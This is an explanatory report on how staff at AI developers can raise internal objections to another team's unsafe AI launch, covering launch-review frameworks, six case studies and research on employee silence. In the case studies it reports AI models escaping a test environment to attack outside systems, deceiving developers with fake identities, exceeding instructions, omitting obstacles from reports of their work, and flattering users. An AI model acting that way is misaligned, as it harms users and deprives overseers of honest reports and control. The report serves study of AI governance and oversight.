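# Raising Concerns About Another Team's Unsafe AI Launch Through Internal Channels

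## Who decides whether an AI product launches?

An employee at an AI company may come to believe that another team is about to release an unsafe product. Raising the concern internally means telling that team and, if the disagreement persists, escalating it, which means taking it to someone with more authority through a route the company recognises. Unlike whistleblowing to a regulator or the press, this keeps the concern inside the company.

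In most AI products, one group trains a large model and another writes the software around it. Some products are agents, programs in which a model carries out tasks by itself. In this report, the owning team is the team that builds a product and is responsible for launching it, and the objector is an employee outside that team who thinks the launch is unsafe. The objector rarely has a vote on the launch, and what they can sensibly ask for depends largely on who votes and when.

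### From trained model to public release

Developers' safety frameworks, published rules that link dangerous capabilities to required safeguards, give the best public view of the path to launch. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the staff responsible for testing run automated tests on every covered model before deployment. They set in advance the scores that would suggest a dangerous capability, then send the results in a Capabilities Report to the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), a panel of staff from across the company. The SAG can find that the model has crossed a threshold, find that it has not, or prolong testing by asking for a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or expert red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make the model fail).

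It is easiest for an outsider to object here, because the objection can take the form of one more test. OpenAI added a similar test of its own in 2026, after models under evaluation escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Staff turned the hardest tasks from that evaluation into traps, to see whether a model would attack the surrounding systems instead of doing its assigned work. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the older GPT-5.6 Sol fell for the trap in 56% of tests without its production safeguards, and the new GPT-6 Astra never did. An outsider who knows a specific way to break a product can also take it to a red team, without first winning an argument about the launch. Google's content red team, which looks for failures that standard tests miss, completed more than 350 exercises in 2025, according to Google's *Progress Report*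 (2026).

For a covered launch at OpenAI, staff next write a Safeguards Report that lists each way severe harm could happen, the safeguard against it, the evidence that the safeguard works, the remaining risk and any notable limits of the information. The product team usually has to build the safeguards, and the SAG judges whether they are enough. A gap in the report is still fairly easy to fix at this stage. Google's browsing agent in Chrome, for instance, needs a person's confirmation before it makes a payment or posts on social media, and a separate model can block actions that don't fit the user's request. A team can add a confirmation step like that without cancelling the launch.

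Launch review is the set of checks and approvals a product must pass before users get it. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) can recommend deployment, ask for more evidence about the safeguards, or find them insufficient and propose other conditions. OpenAI asks the group to keep its recommendations as targeted and non-disruptive as possible, so reviewers can more easily adopt an objection that proposes a specific remedy than a demand to stop. By this stage, changes are harder to make, and the owning team may have promised customers a date.

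A company can approve a staged rollout, in which it releases a product to a small share of users and widens access if measurements allow. OpenAI released its Astra model in stages. On 7 August 2026 it determined that the model might have critical cybersecurity capabilities, and it delayed parts of development and release while staff strengthened the protections. It released Astra on 3 September, but gave the advanced cybersecurity functions first to a small group of testers. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that monitoring covers all external use in which Astra operates tools. When the monitor stops a task, users of ChatGPT or the coding tool Codex may be able to review the action before the task continues.

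An objector who has failed to stop a launch can still negotiate the size of the first group of users and the rollback threshold, which is a measured level of harm, agreed before launch, at which the company withdraws or restricts the product. The team that owns the product will accept a threshold more readily before release than afterward, when it would mean taking something away from users.

A hold, which stops a launch until a stated condition is met, is harder to get than advice. OpenAI lets staff below the executives pause training and internal testing. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how the most serious monitoring alerts page the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity if they cannot rule out a real problem within 30 minutes. The Preparedness Framework has no equivalent for a product launch.

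Many products do not go through this whole process. On 29 September 2026, OpenAI (2026) added an appendix to Astra's system card, the safety document published with a model, to cover "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra. The Preparedness Framework applies to an agent that substantially advances the capability frontier, or to a deployment change that means the existing reports no longer reasonably apply. An ordinary product on an already reviewed model may meet neither condition. The SAG decides ambiguous cases, so it is worth asking early whether a launch is covered.

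### Who holds the decision at each developer

At OpenAI, the chief executive or someone they designate makes every final go/no-go decision and accepts whatever risk remains. The SAG only advises. Leadership appoints its members and chair and can decide without it, so the group cannot block a decision by delaying. The board is above the chief executive and can reverse a decision. Its Safety and Security Committee, which dates from May 2024, can review decisions and demand information, and according to OpenAI (2025) it oversees major model releases. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a May 2026 document written to meet Californian and European rules, refers to the same allocation of roles. OpenAI said in August that it would revise the Preparedness Framework, so an objector there should check for a newer version.

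It became less clear over the summer of 2026 who assesses risks at OpenAI. In July, Chen (2026) reported in *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* that one executive would take charge of both research and safety. In August, the company was reported to have dissolved its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. The Financial Times dated that change to the end of July. OpenAI denies dissolving the team. A spokesperson told TNW that it still exists and that the leads for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement all report to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. In both accounts, as set out in TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), senior staff in existing teams are now responsible for areas such as biology and cybersecurity.

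Under the framework, the SAG determines thresholds and the chief executive decides on deployment, and neither role depends on a separate Preparedness team. TNW therefore overstated the team's formal authority when it wrote that a named team owned the call on critical thresholds under the old structure. CTech's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks* reports that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, defended the change as a deeper integration of research, safety and model development. He has a point, because analysts who sit with the engineers see problems sooner, but they also work closer to the people who have a launch date to meet. In practice, the change affects whom an objector should contact. It is clear who handles a concern about pathogens, but a concern about an agent that oversteps its user's instructions could fall to several people or to none of the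 three leads.

Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, jointly decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and what that means for deployment. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body. The board and trust must give explicit approval only when the argument for going ahead relies heavily on the claim that Anthropic's models add little to the risk other developers already create. Since April 2026, the trust can also request an outside review, according to Anthropic's list of changes (2026).

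At Anthropic, a well-made objection can reach the board without anyone escalating it. Staff who draft a Risk Report, the company's periodic assessment of its models, must seek internal feedback on weak methods and missing evidence. That feedback goes to the two people who decide, and afterwards to the board and the trust. The timing is poor for objecting to a particular launch, because Risk Reports come out every three to six months, with extra analyses only for markedly more capable or riskier models.

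Google reviews models separately from the products built on them. Google DeepMind's Launch Review forum approves model releases, while applications go through central expert risk reviews and several separate forums. Someone worried about an application could therefore spend days waiting on the wrong forum. For models, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets the conditions for accepting risk. A model that reaches a critical capability level needs a safety case, which is a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. An outside commentary, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, criticised the framework's governance section as thin and too reliant on internal judgement.

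Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* describes a central oversight process that verifies before release that teams have dealt with the risks. According to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, Microsoft's rules let models rated low or medium risk launch with appropriate safeguards, while those rated high or critical need further review and mitigation first. Lagonsin (2026), in *Microsoft tightens AI governance as agentic risks rise*, reported that the company has reorganised its internal standard around models, platform services and applications, so an objector needs to know which layer the product belongs to. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) has a section on the deployment decision and the reporting channels.

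The February 2025 version of Meta's Frontier AI Framework let a leadership team approve a model, request more testing, or require further mitigations. That version is nearly two years old, so a Meta employee should check for a newer one before relying on it.

### When the product belongs to a peer team

A manager can settle a safety disagreement within a team by changing the plan. When the objection comes from a peer team, the lowest-ranking manager over both teams may be an executive, who has little time and may be the person due to approve the launch.

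The objector also sees only part of the evidence. They may hear about a bad test result from a colleague or see a slide in a shared channel, but not learn that the owning team fixed the problem the following week. OpenAI lets employees request a summary of test results and of the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation on capabilities and safeguards, with limits for highly sensitive information. Anthropic shares unredacted Risk Reports with at least 200 employees and lightly redacted ones with all regular-clearance staff. These provisions help only a little, because they concern what the safety frameworks cover and don't clearly entitle anyone to see an ordinary product's test log, which is usually what the objector wants.

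### An invented case

The following example is invented. A team at an AI developer has built an agent that works in users' email accounts, and it is due to launch in nine days. In 6 of 400 test tasks, or 1.5%, the agent sent a message without permission. It would launch to 50,000 users, each giving it about 10 tasks a day. An employee on another team has seen these figures and thinks the agent should not launch in its current state.

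If 50,000 users each ran 10 tasks a day, a 1.5% failure rate would produce 7,500 unauthorised messages a day, or roughly one per user per week, which explains the alarm. This estimate is uncertain because it is based on only six failures. A 95% confidence interval for the failure rate runs from about 0.7% to 3.2%, or roughly 3,400 to 16,000 messages a day.

Even that range holds only if the test tasks resemble real ones. The true rate is lower if the testers picked hard cases on purpose, and may be higher if they used tidy mailboxes. The figures also leave out what the six messages contained, so a duplicate meeting reply and a salary figure sent to a client each count as one failure. A first release to 500 users would produce about 5,000 tasks in a day, more than twelve times the whole test set. At the measured rate, that would mean about 75 unauthorised messages.

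### Three kinds of objection

If a company has a written rule that an agent must get the user's consent before sending anything, an objection that the launch would break this rule depends on what the rule requires and what the agent did. The objection should go to the people who enforce the rule, including the governance function, which consists of the compliance, legal, risk and board bodies that check whether decisions follow the company's rules. Both OpenAI and Anthropic have channels for reporting suspected breaches of their safety frameworks.

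The objector needs the exact text of the rule. ConductAtlas' *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework*, a third-party summary, states that no model is broadly deployed without an approved safety case. The framework itself applies that requirement to models at critical capability levels, so an objector who relied on the summary would be citing a rule that doesn't cover most launches. Safety frameworks are unlikely to contain a rule about email anyway. OpenAI defines the risks in its governance framework as severe harms, including a model's material contribution to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. The consent rule, if there is one, will be in the company's product, privacy or security requirements.

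Suppose no rule settles the matter and everyone agrees that unauthorised messages are a problem, but someone objects that the safeguards against them are inadequate. Testing can do much to resolve that objection, so it belongs with the owning team, the safety function (the staff who test models and products for harm and advise on, or can hold, a launch) and whoever runs the launch review. The objector might ask for a confirmation step that the model cannot skip and then a rerun of the 400 tasks, which may be possible in nine days.

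It is also possible that the person who decides has seen the 1.5%, understands what it means at 50,000 users, and accepts it because most of the messages would be harmless and the product is useful. More test data may not change that person's mind, because the disagreement is about whether the risk is acceptable. Developers acknowledge that their processes include such judgements. Google DeepMind writes that its assessments often involve some subjective analysis and that mitigations should balance safety with innovation, and Anthropic has to explain in each Risk Report whether the benefits justify the risks. This objection has to go to whoever owns the decision, because a compliance office that receives it as a report of a broken rule can truthfully answer that nobody broke one. The objector can ask the decision's owner to accept the risk explicitly and to keep the disagreement on file with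 the decision.

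## What has happened when staff objected to a launch?

At least six internal disputes over AI launches have become public since 2022, through journalists, court filings and the companies themselves. OpenAI cancelled one launch and shelved another. Companies released three products despite objections, and one more reached users in a test before its reviewers had approved it. Much of the evidence comes from anonymous employees or from documents that one side in a lawsuit chose to file, and the companies dispute parts of it.

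### GPT-6.1 Astra: cancelled after internal tests

OpenAI planned to bring GPT-6.1 Astra to ChatGPT and Codex in October 2026. On 28 September, The Wall Street Journal reported that the company had dropped the plan, and OpenAI confirmed it the same day. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, explained that the model showed high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond its instructions without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*).

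The evidence was a comparison between GPT-6.1 and its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. Jain told the Journal that GPT-6.1 did worse in two safety evaluations, and that it fell short on staying within its authorised scope and on reporting its work to users. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) points out that the Journal did not name the evaluations. One may have been a test based on the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra never went beyond its authorised target in that test, so if GPT-6.1 took it too, a single breach would have made its result worse than Astra's.

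OpenAI held the model back over concerns "voiced by its researchers", according to NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026), but the coverage does not identify them or describe an argument with the owning team. Under the Preparedness Framework, the Safety Advisory Group would have made a recommendation and the chief executive would have decided, but it is not public whether that happened. Staff may have run the scheduled tests and agreed from the scores that the model was not ready, so that nobody had to object, or some researchers may have had to argue with colleagues who wanted to ship. The known facts fit both versions, and an objector could learn much about how OpenAI handles dissent only from the second.

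The decision had a commercial cost. It came a day before OpenAI's annual developer conference, and Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, noted that some users were promising to switch to Anthropic's models. But releasing the model would also have hurt OpenAI more than usual that month. The company's agents had breached Hugging Face and accessed Australia's health system database over the summer, and it had just halted some training of its top models on tasks that involve external tools. AI executives were due to meet President Trump the next day. The same test result might have met more resistance a year earlier.

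Jackson credited OpenAI for the decision but objected that no private company should be making it. There was also reason to doubt the baseline. On the day of the cancellation, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that GPT-6 Astra, the model already on sale, carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations at a higher rate than earlier OpenAI models. It created fake identities to deceive developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews. Requiring a new model to be no worse than the last release is convenient for a launch review, because the company already has the scores, but it assumes that the last release was acceptable.

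OpenAI said it would keep the same base model for future versions of GPT-6 while it worked on the failings. On 26 October, it published the *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) for GPT-6.1 Terra. The safety tests for Terra included checks on whether it respected warnings and avoided deceiving users. OpenAI published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on 17 November, seven weeks after the cancellation. It covers the new GPT-6.2 Astra and a more efficient model, GPT-6.2 Sol.

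The new models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations, which test whether a model behaves as its developer intends, but they were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting their work. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes this finding from the system card in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* and adds that similar scores indicate OpenAI is losing ground, because evaluations are likely to become more misleading and the challenge harder. So OpenAI shipped a model with a weakness similar to one of the two that had stopped GPT-6.1. The weakness may well be milder, since the published comparison is with GPT-6 Astra, not the cancelled model. Still, someone who objected in September because of inaccurate reporting would have had reason to object again in November.

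### ChatGPT's adult mode: shelved after the objector had gone

In October 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that ChatGPT would offer erotica to verified adults from December. The company then moved the date to early 2026. Ryan Beiermeister, the vice president who led product policy, opposed the feature. According to the Journal's sources, as summarised in Newser's *OpenAI Fires VP Who Wasn't on Board With 'Adult Mode'* (2026), she doubted that OpenAI could reliably block child-exploitation content or keep minors away from adult material. Some other staff also opposed the plan, as did members of OpenAI's outside advisory council on well-being.

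OpenAI fired Beiermeister in early January 2026, citing sexual discrimination against a male colleague. She calls the allegation "absolutely false". OpenAI praised her work and said that her departure had nothing to do with any issue she had raised. The public evidence doesn't show which account is right. She was fired after she had objected and before the planned launch, which is consistent with retaliation (adverse treatment of an employee for raising a concern) but also with an unrelated complaint that happened to arrive in the same months.

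Her objection was about whether the safeguards worked, which can partly be measured. OpenAI was relying on age prediction, software that estimates whether a person is under 18 from how they use ChatGPT. The Journal reported in March 2026 that at one point the system had classed about 12% of minors as adults, which would let them through. It also reported that in January the advisory council had unanimously warned OpenAI against the feature.

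Later in March the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had shelved adult mode indefinitely. The company said it wanted to study the long-term effects of sexually explicit chats and emotional attachment before deciding on a product. Concern among staff and investors reportedly contributed, but OpenAI was also cutting side projects that month to focus on its main products. Beiermeister's side prevailed, but it is impossible to say how much her own objection mattered.

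### The GPT-4o update: released against testers' instincts

OpenAI has described one case in which it overruled an objection. On 25 April 2025 it released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made the model markedly sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published that May, it explained how the update had passed review.

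The objectors were expert testers, who talk to each new version before launch in what OpenAI informally calls vibe checks. Some of them reported that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. But the results of automated evaluations were good, and in a small A/B test, where some users get the new version and others keep the old one, those with the new version seemed to like it. None of the evaluations OpenAI used to decide on deployment measured sycophancy. OpenAI gave the positive results more weight than the testers' subjective impressions and went ahead with the launch. It has since called that the wrong decision, without saying who made it.

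The A/B test had a flaw that the testers' own assessments did not. During training, OpenAI had added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. People tend to approve of answers that agree with them, so the new signal pushed the model toward agreement and weakened the main reward signal that had been holding sycophancy in check. The A/B test then measured, in effect, whether users approved of the result, so it was unlikely to catch a problem caused by training for approval. A tester who could have explained this before launch would have had a much better argument than "it feels off", because the explanation gives a reason to distrust the favourable evidence.

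Accounts differ on how specific the warning was. OpenAI wrote that its testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy and that some worried more about tone and style. In November 2025, Kashmir Hill and Jennifer Valentino-DeVries reported in The New York Times that the team responsible for ChatGPT's behaviour had found the update too eager to validate users and had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if employees correctly identified the fault but the people who decided on the launch received only a vaguer complaint about style.

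OpenAI promised to formally treat behaviour problems such as deception, unreliability and poor personality as reasons to block a launch, even when it could not measure them perfectly and the A/B results looked good. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing, build evaluations for sycophancy, add an optional early-testing phase for users willing to give feedback, and announce small updates. It had said little about this update because it expected the effects to be subtle. The cancellation of GPT-6.1 seventeen months later is consistent with the first promise, since deception was among the reasons. It is only a partial test, because GPT-6.1 failed on measurements, and the harder case would be a model that scored well but that experienced testers disliked.

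### Google's Bard: a recommendation that did not survive review

In early 2023 Google was hurrying to release Bard, a chatbot meant to compete with ChatGPT. Employees who tried it found many errors. *Google's Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (Davey Alba and Julia Love, Bloomberg, 2023) describes a February message in an internal discussion group that called Bard "worse than useless" and asked the company not to launch it. Nearly 7,000 people viewed the message. One employee had asked Bard how to land a plane and received advice that would have led to a crash. Another found that its scuba diving advice could cause serious injury or death.

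In March, two Google employees who reviewed AI products formally objected to the launch of Bard. Their risk assessment concluded that it was not ready. Nico Grant and Karen Weise (2023) reported in the New York Times article *In A.I. Race, Microsoft and Google Choose Speed Over Caution* that Jen Gennai, director of Google's Responsible Innovation group, removed the recommendation from the document and played down the severity of the risks. Bloomberg's sources said that she overruled the assessment. Google opened Bard to users in the United States and Britain on 21 March, with a waiting list, and called it an experiment.

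Gennai disputes this account. She told the Times that reviewers were not supposed to say whether to proceed, because Bard was an experiment, and that she had corrected inaccurate assumptions and added more risks and harms to the document. She told Bloomberg that the decision was not hers alone. She said she passed the expanded analysis to senior leaders in product, research and business, who judged that a limited experimental launch was appropriate with further training, stronger guardrails and disclaimers.

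The two accounts are closer than they appear. Gennai's reply implies that she did not think it was the reviewers' job to recommend against launching, and it leaves open whether she removed such a recommendation. If she did, the senior leaders may have received a longer list of risks without learning that the people who wrote the first version thought Bard should wait. Leaders would expect any new product to have some risks, so the reviewers' conclusion was probably the most informative part of the document.

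Google also said that it had limited the release because of these internal debates. If that is accurate, the objectors partly succeeded. A waiting list does little to protect a person who follows dangerous diving advice, but it reduces how many people can receive such advice before the company fixes the fault.

### Meta's companion chatbots: senior staff against the chief executive

Reuters reported that internal messages at Meta show child-safety staff objecting, from early 2024, to chatbots designed for companionship, including romantic and sexual conversation. The messages became public in January 2026 through a filing in a lawsuit by New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, who accuses Meta of failing to protect children on Facebook and Instagram.

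Staff raised two concerns in the messages. The first was that adults could create romantic characters portrayed as under 18. Ravi Sinha, the head of child-safety policy, wrote in January 2024 that building and marketing such a product was neither advisable nor defensible. Antigone Davis, Meta's global head of safety, agreed. The second concern was that teenagers would use the companions for romance or sex. Nick Clegg, then the president of global affairs, feared that this could become the main way teenagers used them, and asked in an email whether Meta wanted its products to be known for that.

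These objectors were senior, and they raised the matter early enough to change the design. They partly succeeded. According to a message from February 2024, Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, thought that the chatbots should not have explicit conversations with younger teenagers and that adults should not have romantic exchanges with under-18 characters. But according to a summary of a meeting that month, he wanted less restrictive rules than staff had proposed and framed the issue as one of choice and non-censorship. In a March message, an employee wrote that staff had pushed hard for parental controls that could turn the chatbots off, but that the AI group's leaders had refused, citing a decision by Zuckerberg.

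Meta says the state selected its documents selectively. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, argued that even these documents show Zuckerberg directing that explicit chatbots should not be available to younger users, which is a fair reading of the February message. The filing quotes nothing Zuckerberg wrote himself, so his views come from subordinates' summaries. The filing is therefore weaker evidence of exactly what he decided than of the objections, which the objectors wrote themselves.

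Meta began restricting the products after Reuters reported, in August 2025, that internal guidelines had allowed its chatbots to have "sensual" conversations with children. The company confirmed the guidelines were authentic and removed the passages. It later announced parental controls, and in January 2026 it suspended teenagers' access to its AI characters until a new version was ready. Staff had asked for roughly this almost two years earlier. By then the company faced press coverage, questions from Congress and an approaching trial, any of which probably influenced it more than the staff's original messages.

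### GPT-4 in Bing: a test that skipped the safety board

In late 2022 Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released, with some users of its Bing search engine in India. The two companies had a joint Deployment Safety Board that was supposed to approve such uses beforehand, but it had not approved the test.

Nobody could object to the test in advance, because the people with reason to object did not know about it. According to Keach Hagey's 2025 account in The Wall Street Journal, OpenAI's independent directors found out when an employee stopped one of them in a hallway as the director left a six-hour board meeting where no one had mentioned the test. At about the same time, Altman told the board that the joint safety board had approved three contentious features of GPT-4. Helen Toner, one of the directors, asked for the paperwork and found that the safety board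 had approved only one.

The public learned of the test in June 2024 from Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. He told Kevin Roose of The New York Times that the safety board learned of it only through reports that Bing was behaving strangely toward users, and then did nothing to stop a wider release. Microsoft first denied that the test had used GPT-4, then said that Bing had run a small trial that mixed in results from an early version of the model. Its spokesman, Frank Shaw, acknowledged that the safety board had not reviewed the trial beforehand and said that approval came later.

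This is the clearest of the six cases on procedure, because Microsoft conceded the facts. The employee in the hallway needed to know only that the rule required approval and that nobody had given it, and did not have to show that the model was dangerous. The information reached people who had formal power over OpenAI but not over Microsoft, and it came too late to prevent the test. According to Hagey, it added to the directors' distrust of Altman, whom they removed in November 2023. He returned within days, and three of the four directors who had voted against him lost their seats.

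### What the six cases have in common

| Case | Evidence | When staff objected | Who could hold the launch | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Astra, 2026 | Two evaluations, both worse than for the previous model | Before a release planned for the next month | The chief executive; the head of safety systems publicly defended the hold | Cancelled; GPT-6.2 Astra came out seven weeks later |
| Adult mode, 2025–26 | Doubts about age checks and blocking of illegal content | Before launch | Executives above the objector | Shelved, after OpenAI had fired the objector |
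| GPT-4o update, 2025 | Testers' impressions, against good scores | At the end of testing | Not the testers | Released, then withdrawn within days |
| Bard, 2023 | Written risk assessment and examples of dangerous answers | In the weeks before launch | Senior leaders; the reviewers only advised | Released as a limited experiment |
| Meta's companions, 2024 | Professional judgement about harm to minors | During design and early release | The chief executive | Released with some of the limits staff wanted |
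| GPT-4 in Bing, 2022 | A missing approval | After the test had begun | The joint safety board, which Microsoft had bypassed | Test went ahead; approval came afterward |

At OpenAI, the objection to GPT-6.1 was backed by measurements and succeeded, while the objection to the GPT-4o update rested on testers' impressions and failed. There are too few cases to tell whether the measurements made the difference, because the two cases also differed in other ways. The evidence against GPT-6.1 came from OpenAI's own evaluations and had the support of its head of safety systems, while the testers of GPT-4o seem to have had no comparable ally. The industry was also slowing down in September 2026 and racing in April 2025.

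The authority to hold a launch seems to matter more than seniority. Clegg, Davis and Beiermeister were all senior, but none of them had that authority, so they had to persuade the person who did, just as a junior engineer would. The reviewers at Google were in an even weaker position because they relied on a director to pass their assessment to the decision-makers. In the Bing case, a body with the authority to hold the launch existed, but Microsoft went ahead without asking it.

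Meta's staff objected early, while the rules for the product were still under discussion, but got only some of what they wanted because the disagreement was about which risks were acceptable. Objecting early helps more when the extra time can be used to test or build something. If someone had asked for a sycophancy evaluation a few weeks before the GPT-4o update, OpenAI could have written one, as it did afterward.

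Few of these people were in the position of an engineer on a neighbouring team who has seen a worrying slide. Most were reviewers, testers or policy executives whose jobs included judging the product. The closest matches are the OpenAI employee whose remark in the hallway was heard by one person, who happened to be a board member, and the Google employee who posted the message about Bard. Thousands of people read that message, but it didn't stop the launch.

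### Why the cases give no success rate

Two of the six products did not launch, but this doesn't show that objections succeed a third of the time, because whether a dispute becomes public depends partly on how it ends. If an objector asks for a confirmation step and the owning team adds it, nobody has a reason to call a reporter, and the company has little reason to publish the exchange. Disputes that end in a firing or an open letter are much more visible. OpenAI's firing of three researchers in October 2026 became news, as did Microsoft engineer Shane Jones's complaint about the company's image generator.

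The public record can be badly misleading, as an invented example shows. Suppose staff at one company raise 100 objections, and the company fixes the problem in 80 cases and refuses in 20. If 1 in 40 of the fixes and 1 in 5 of the refusals become public, outsiders see two successes and four failures. A second company also receives 100 objections, but it fixes the problem in 20 cases and refuses in 80. If 1 in 10 of its fixes and 1 in 20 of its refusals become public, outsiders again see two successes and four failures, even though an objector at the first company is four times as likely to succeed.

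If a share *q* of objections succeeds, and a success becomes public with probability *a* and a failure with probability *b*, the share of successes among public cases is *qa* / (*qa* + (1 − *q*)*b*). Nobody outside the companies knows *a* or *b*, so outsiders can't work out *q* from public cases, however many there are.

The six cases became public in ways that favour certain kinds of story. OpenAI explained the GPT-4o decision after users had already noticed the fault. The Meta messages emerged because a state sued, and its lawyers had a strong incentive to choose the most damaging ones. Former or anonymous employees described the disputes over Bard and Bing. In the GPT-6.1 case, by contrast, the company benefited from confirming the story, because a cancelled launch is good evidence that it takes safety seriously. A company might publicise one such decision and say nothing about ten launches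 it allowed over similar objections.

The same filter hides objections that were wrong. If an employee had warned in 2023 that a minor update was dangerous, and the company had released it without harm, there would have been no scandal and probably no article. The public cases may therefore make objectors look more reliable than they are on average. They also leave out concerns that employees never voiced, including those of anyone who kept quiet after seeing Beiermeister dismissed, whatever the true reason was.

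An employee of an AI developer can learn more than the public record shows by asking the staff who run launch review. They should know how many of the past year's launches they delayed, changed or let through after a written objection.

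## How should the objection first be put to the other team?

An objector should normally start with the owning team, whose members know the product best and may be able to fix a fault within days. OpenAI, for example, prefers employees to try normal business channels first. But many people with a concern never raise it with the team, and their reasons for staying silent affect how an objector should handle the conversation.

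### Why employees keep quiet

Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003), in *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*, interviewed 40 full-time employees recruited from part-time MBA classes. Of these, 34 had at least once felt unable to raise an important issue with their bosses. Thirty percent feared being labeled a "troublemaker", "tattletale" or something similar, and 27.5% feared damaging relationships they needed to do their jobs. A quarter thought that speaking up would change nothing, 22.5% feared punishment such as losing a promotion, and 20% did not want to hurt or embarrass someone else.

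The topic people avoided most often was the performance or competence of a colleague or boss, which 37.5% mentioned avoiding, though forty volunteers can give only a rough idea of how common each fear is. An objection to another team's launch can easily sound like a complaint about a colleague's performance or competence, even if the objector only means that the product has a fault.

People sometimes stay silent less out of fear than from a sense that speaking up would be out of place. *Implicit Voice Theories* (Detert and Edmondson, 2011) reports four studies of the unspoken rules behind this silence, beginning with interviews at a large corporation, and identifies five widely held beliefs. As summarised in From the pages' *Implicit voice theories* (2012), people believe that speaking up has bad consequences for them, that they need solid data or a solution first, that they must not bypass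 the boss, that they must not embarrass the boss, and that the boss will identify with whatever they criticise. Ragan's *5 reasons employees keep their mouths shut* notes that all five beliefs are about authority figures. The belief about solid data could do particular harm before a launch, because an outsider who waits for complete data may still be waiting on launch day, even though the owning team has the data and could often answer the question in a few minutes.

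People also keep quiet because they assume someone else will speak. Hussain, Shu and colleagues (2019) found in *The voice bystander effect* that employees were less willing to tell a manager about a problem when they thought others knew about it too. According to Maryland Smith (2019), the business school that publicised the work, the researchers surveyed 132 employees and their managers at an electronics company, then ran experiments with 163 undergraduates and 440 working adults. The effect remained after they controlled for whether people felt safe speaking and whether they expected it to help. Forty people may therefore see a bad test result in a shared channel without any of them raising it with the team.

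Over half of the 421 software developers in a survey reported by IT Brew's *What to do when faced with a moral dilemma as a developer* (2026) regretted the social impact of something they had worked on at their current company. *It's about power* (Widder, Zhen and colleagues, 2023) draws on 115 survey responses and 21 interviews about engineers' ethical concerns and what became of them. Narrow concerns were easier to resolve than broad ones. For example, when one engineer reported a possible bug in simulations of construction cranes, the company investigated at once and traced it to a data entry error.

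The same engineer had less success when he objected that a feature that rounded off GPS coordinates could wrongly deny people flood insurance. He suggested that the software return "maybe" for houses near the boundary, so that someone could check them. The client refused, and his manager threatened to fire him. A sensible technical proposal is sometimes not enough. Widder and colleagues recruited people who already had a concern to report, so we can't tell from their study how often objections succeed.

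Most of this research is about speaking up to people with more authority. Milliken and colleagues, Detert and Edmondson, and Hussain and colleagues all studied this, and the engineers in the study by Widder and colleagues mostly faced managers and clients. The lead of a peer team usually can't fire the objector, so fear of punishment should matter less. Fear of a bad reputation may matter just as much, since the two teams will probably have to work together again. People can also stay silent with colleagues of equal rank. O'Donovan and McAuliffe's *A systematic review exploring the content and outcomes of interventions* (2020) reports that only 25% of anaesthesiologists in one simulated operation spoke up to a fellow anaesthesiologist.

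In *Voice Flows to and around Leaders*, Detert, Burris and colleagues (2013) asked 117 managers and professionals about times they had raised an issue with a coworker, with their own boss and with the manager of another unit. Respondents thought the coworker could resolve the issue in 21% of cases, compared with 37% for the other unit's manager and 50% for their own boss. A second study covered 801 employees in 93 units of nine North American credit unions. Units performed better when more people took ideas to the unit's leader, even when those people came from other units. Units performed worse when employees mostly spoke to coworkers who had little power to change anything.

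The credit union results are correlations, and staff in a badly run unit may have more to complain about. Ideas for running a credit union are also less contentious than objections to a launch. Still, the results support approaching whoever can change the product before discussing the fault widely with people who can't.

### From the first check to an agreed date

An objector should first read the launch documents they can access. They need to know which version of the product the worrying result came from, what the test measured, whether the team has since changed anything, and how many users will get the product first. An afternoon of reading is usually enough, and after that it is quicker to ask the team.

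It also helps to have one trusted colleague check the reasoning. Anaesthesiologists said that uncertainty about the issue was one of the main things that stopped them from speaking up, and that a second opinion was one of the main things that helped. In the first study by Detert and colleagues, people who went to the manager of another unit had talked to someone else first in 70% of the cases where the order of events was clear. But consulting ten people amounts to campaigning, and the team will probably hear about it from one of them.

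The objector should speak privately with the person on the owning team who can change the plan, usually the product or engineering lead. A friend on the team who shared the test result may agree with the objection but have no say in the launch. The objector should ask that friend before quoting anything they passed on. Privacy matters because a lead who first hears the objection in a meeting has to defend the team in front of others. *The influence of professional identity on how the receiver receives and responds*, a study of how hospital staff said they would react to imagined challenges from colleagues, found that the presence of other people affected the response.

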